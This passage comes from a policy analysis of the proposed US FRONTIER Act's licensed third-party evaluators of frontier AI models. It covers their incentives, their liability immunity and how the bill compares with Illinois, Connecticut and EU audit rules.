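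Even then, the second IVO might find it hard to show that the first was wrong. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree widely about a new model's benefits, and even more widely about its risk. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate held on 1 December, where Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. He suggested using those of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His members would like predictable rules, but he is right that the threat of punishment does little without an agreed standard.

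The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for violations but sets no fine for IVOs. This leaves revocation as the main penalty, and the Under Secretary may hesitate to impose it for a moderate mistake, especially if only a few IVOs exist. The person in charge of an assessment must still sign it and certify that it omits nothing material. Gao and colleagues cite research on financial auditors which suggests that naming the responsible partner can improve accountability.

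### The case for and against immunity

If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, the bill protects the IVO from lawsuits over the resulting losses, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and carelessness does not qualify, however serious. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

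This protection is broad. The bill counts property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, yet if a rogue model destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied in its report. Criminal law would presumably still apply. Immunity depends only on whether the IVO had a licence at the time of the assessment, so an IVO that later lost its licence for bad work would still be protected for that work.

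The immunity covers losses connected with a catastrophe that actually happens, so victims of a miss would have almost no claim against the IVO. But the bill does not appear to stop a developer from suing the IVO over sales lost because of a false alarm. In the threshold formula, M falls and F stays the same, which raises the threshold and makes an IVO less likely to report a problem. This may be an oversight, and contracts could fix it by having developers waive such claims.

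Supporters of immunity can point out that a catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator owns. METR has at most a few dozen staff, and the cost of defending one large lawsuit might close an organisation that size even if it won. Insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks. Without protection, the most knowledgeable specialists might refuse to apply for a licence, and those who did apply might report every conceivable danger to protect themselves. Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill gives it no such immunity.

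Opponents of immunity argue that the threat of a lawsuit gives an evaluator a reason to be careful when a regulator is not watching. The strength of that reason depends on how much the evaluator has to lose. Suppose a real fault has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and victims who sue a careless IVO would win half the time. An IVO with $10 million would expect to lose only $50,000 by missing the fault. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing a $5 million contract by 50 percentage points, its expected cost to the IVO would be $2.5 million, so the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect the IVO's decision.

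An accounting firm with $1 billion at stake would expect to lose $5 million from the same miss, which is more than the lost business. If it faced no other penalties, it would report any fault that it thought at least 50% likely. Immunity therefore reduces deterrence very little for a small nonprofit but considerably for a large firm, which also needs less protection.

A better rule would distinguish between them. Congress could cap an IVO's liability for negligence at a multiple of its fees, or protect only IVOs that followed their approved methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second approach, in which legal protection depends on following established good practice and leaves no gap in liability. This would suit the bill, which requires every IVO to submit a detailed plan of its methods to get a licence. But it would also give IVOs a reason to follow the plan rigidly when a new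 kind of model calls for something else, so the plan would need frequent updates.

The immunity has had little public attention. The June draft of the legislation included a liability shield for IVOs, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention one. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

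### Audit rules in the states and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary and will have up to five IVOs. Weil says that a certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't shield it completely. The certificate is valuable mainly to companies that expect lawsuits, so those most eager to buy one may also have the most to hide. With so few IVOs, these companies will find it harder to shop for a lenient one, although they would need only one.

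The European Union has more experience of compulsory audits of technology companies. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers frontier models more directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares Article 37 and the code with the two audits in the American bill.

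| Audit | Who selects and pays | Rules on fees and other business | Who receives the report | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | No fee that depends on the result; no financial interest in each other | The developer, which then publishes a redacted version | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Mostly left to regulations | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted version | The Under Secretary, who can revoke the licence |
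| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | No fee that depends on the result; no related non-audit services for 12 months before or after; no more than 10 consecutive years of audits | The platform, which sends it to regulators and publishes a version within three months | No dedicated inspector |
| EU code of practice | Normally the developer | The evaluator must be independent and qualified | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's own report on the model | No licensing body |

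Article 37 has the most precise rules on independence. Its 12-month limit on other services would stop a firm from auditing a system it had just helped to design. The White House accord allows such audits. The 10-year limit on repeat audits is much looser, because an auditor that hopes for nine renewals has plenty of reason to please its client. Article 37 also has no body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.

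The American bill has the opposite weakness. It creates an official who can inspect and punish IVOs but leaves most of the independence rules for later. A legislator could reasonably take the licensing system from the American bill and the limits on outside business from the other.

Article 37 requires the auditor to give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor that wants to satisfy both the regulator and its client will be inclined to choose "positive with comments". The law reduces the harm by requiring any platform that receives less than a fully positive opinion to respond to the recommendations within a month and justify any it does not follow.

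The code of practice gives developers the most freedom. A developer can go without an outside evaluator only after searching early for one, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. But the developer also decides who is qualified, and a developer that fears an evaluation has little reason to search hard.

### The bill's prospects in Congress

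The FRONTIER Act is still far from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November. No hearing seems to have taken place.

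The main dispute is over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits of catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targets. But on 19 November her office released an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full revised text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the clauses on IVOs and immunity may change too.

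If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Keith reports that none of the three panellists at the December debate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. One of them, the state legislator Doug Fiefia, said Utah is considering its own compulsory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.
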